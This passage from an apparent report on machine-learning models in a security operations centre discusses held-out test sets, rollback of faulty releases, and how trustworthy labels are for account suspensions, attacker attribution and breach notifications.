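A fixed test set protects against gradual decline. The SOC keeps a set of old alerts with confirmed outcomes, never trains on them, and tests every new version of the model on them. In the example of 1,000 alerts, the measured recall of 100% was calculated from the loop's own labels. A fixed set containing confirmed attacks like the 14 that everyone missed would have shown the drop in recall in later cycles.

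The test set has to include attacks that someone found without the model's help, for instance through a customer's report or a simulated intrusion. Otherwise it will omit the same attacks the model misses. The test set also becomes outdated, so the SOC needs a second set that it keeps updating with recent alerts. A version that improves on recent alerts but fails on old ones may no longer detect an attack that criminals still use. Canale's results suggest keeping a third group of attack types entirely out of training, to test whether the model can detect new types.

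If a release turns out badly, the SOC should be able to restore the earlier model within minutes. That may not be enough, because in a system like the one at Sophos, wrong verdicts would remain in the running counts and keep lowering the scores of similar alerts. L2DHF's stored answers would also remain. The SOC therefore has to save dated copies of the labels, counts and thresholds along with the model, and re-examine the alerts that the faulty version closed.

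### Which outcomes make reliable labels

Audits and test sets depend on someone eventually learning the right answer. The chances of that differ greatly between suspensions, attributions and breach notices.

| Decision | Best evidence of the right answer | When it arrives | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a work account | The owner's account, checked through a separate channel, and logs of what the user did | Hours or days | Nobody complained |
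| Naming an attacker | A confession, leaked records or evidence tested at trial | Years later, if ever | Other reports repeat the accusation |
| Notifying a breach | Forensic findings about the data, and a regulator's or court's ruling on the duty to report | Weeks for the findings, often much longer for a ruling | The regulator did not respond |

Suspensions of suspected stolen accounts yield the best labels. An accountant whose account was used from São Paulo can say whether she was there, and her answer usually settles whether the account was stolen, unless she is a suspect herself. The label should record who controlled the account, not whether an administrator restored it, because help desks also restore accounts after real break-ins. Bans for breaking platform rules are harder to label because two competent reviewers may disagree about the rule even when the facts are clear. The label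 then records an interpretation that a later policy may change.

Attribution yields very few reliable labels. A SOC can often confirm that two intrusions used the same server, and a model can learn to group attacks from such facts. Published accusations are a poor source of labels because they record only whom people have blamed. It is safer to record the suspected group with a probability, the evidence and its date, and to exclude the case from accuracy tests until an independent source establishes who was responsible.

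Breach notification produces at least two labels, and a SOC should keep them separate. The first is whether an intruder opened the personnel mailbox, a factual question that the SOC may be able to settle from logs. The second is whether the company had to report the breach, which is a legal judgement that a regulator usually makes only when something has gone wrong. Most reports end without a ruling, and the regulator may never learn of breaches that a company decided not to report. Later events are not a reliable guide to the second label either, because the legal test is how much risk people faced when the company made its decision, and that risk can be high even if no fraud follows.

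There are also too few notices to learn from. A company that reports three breaches a year would need more than 30 years to collect 100 examples, and the law would change several times in that period. Companies could pool anonymised cases, or regulators could publish more examples with their reasoning. Until then, a company can retrain the parts of the system that find files and count records, because people can check those results. For the legal judgement, giving the model the current rules and the regulator's published examples would work better than training it on the company's past decisions, since the company may have failed to report some breaches that it should have.
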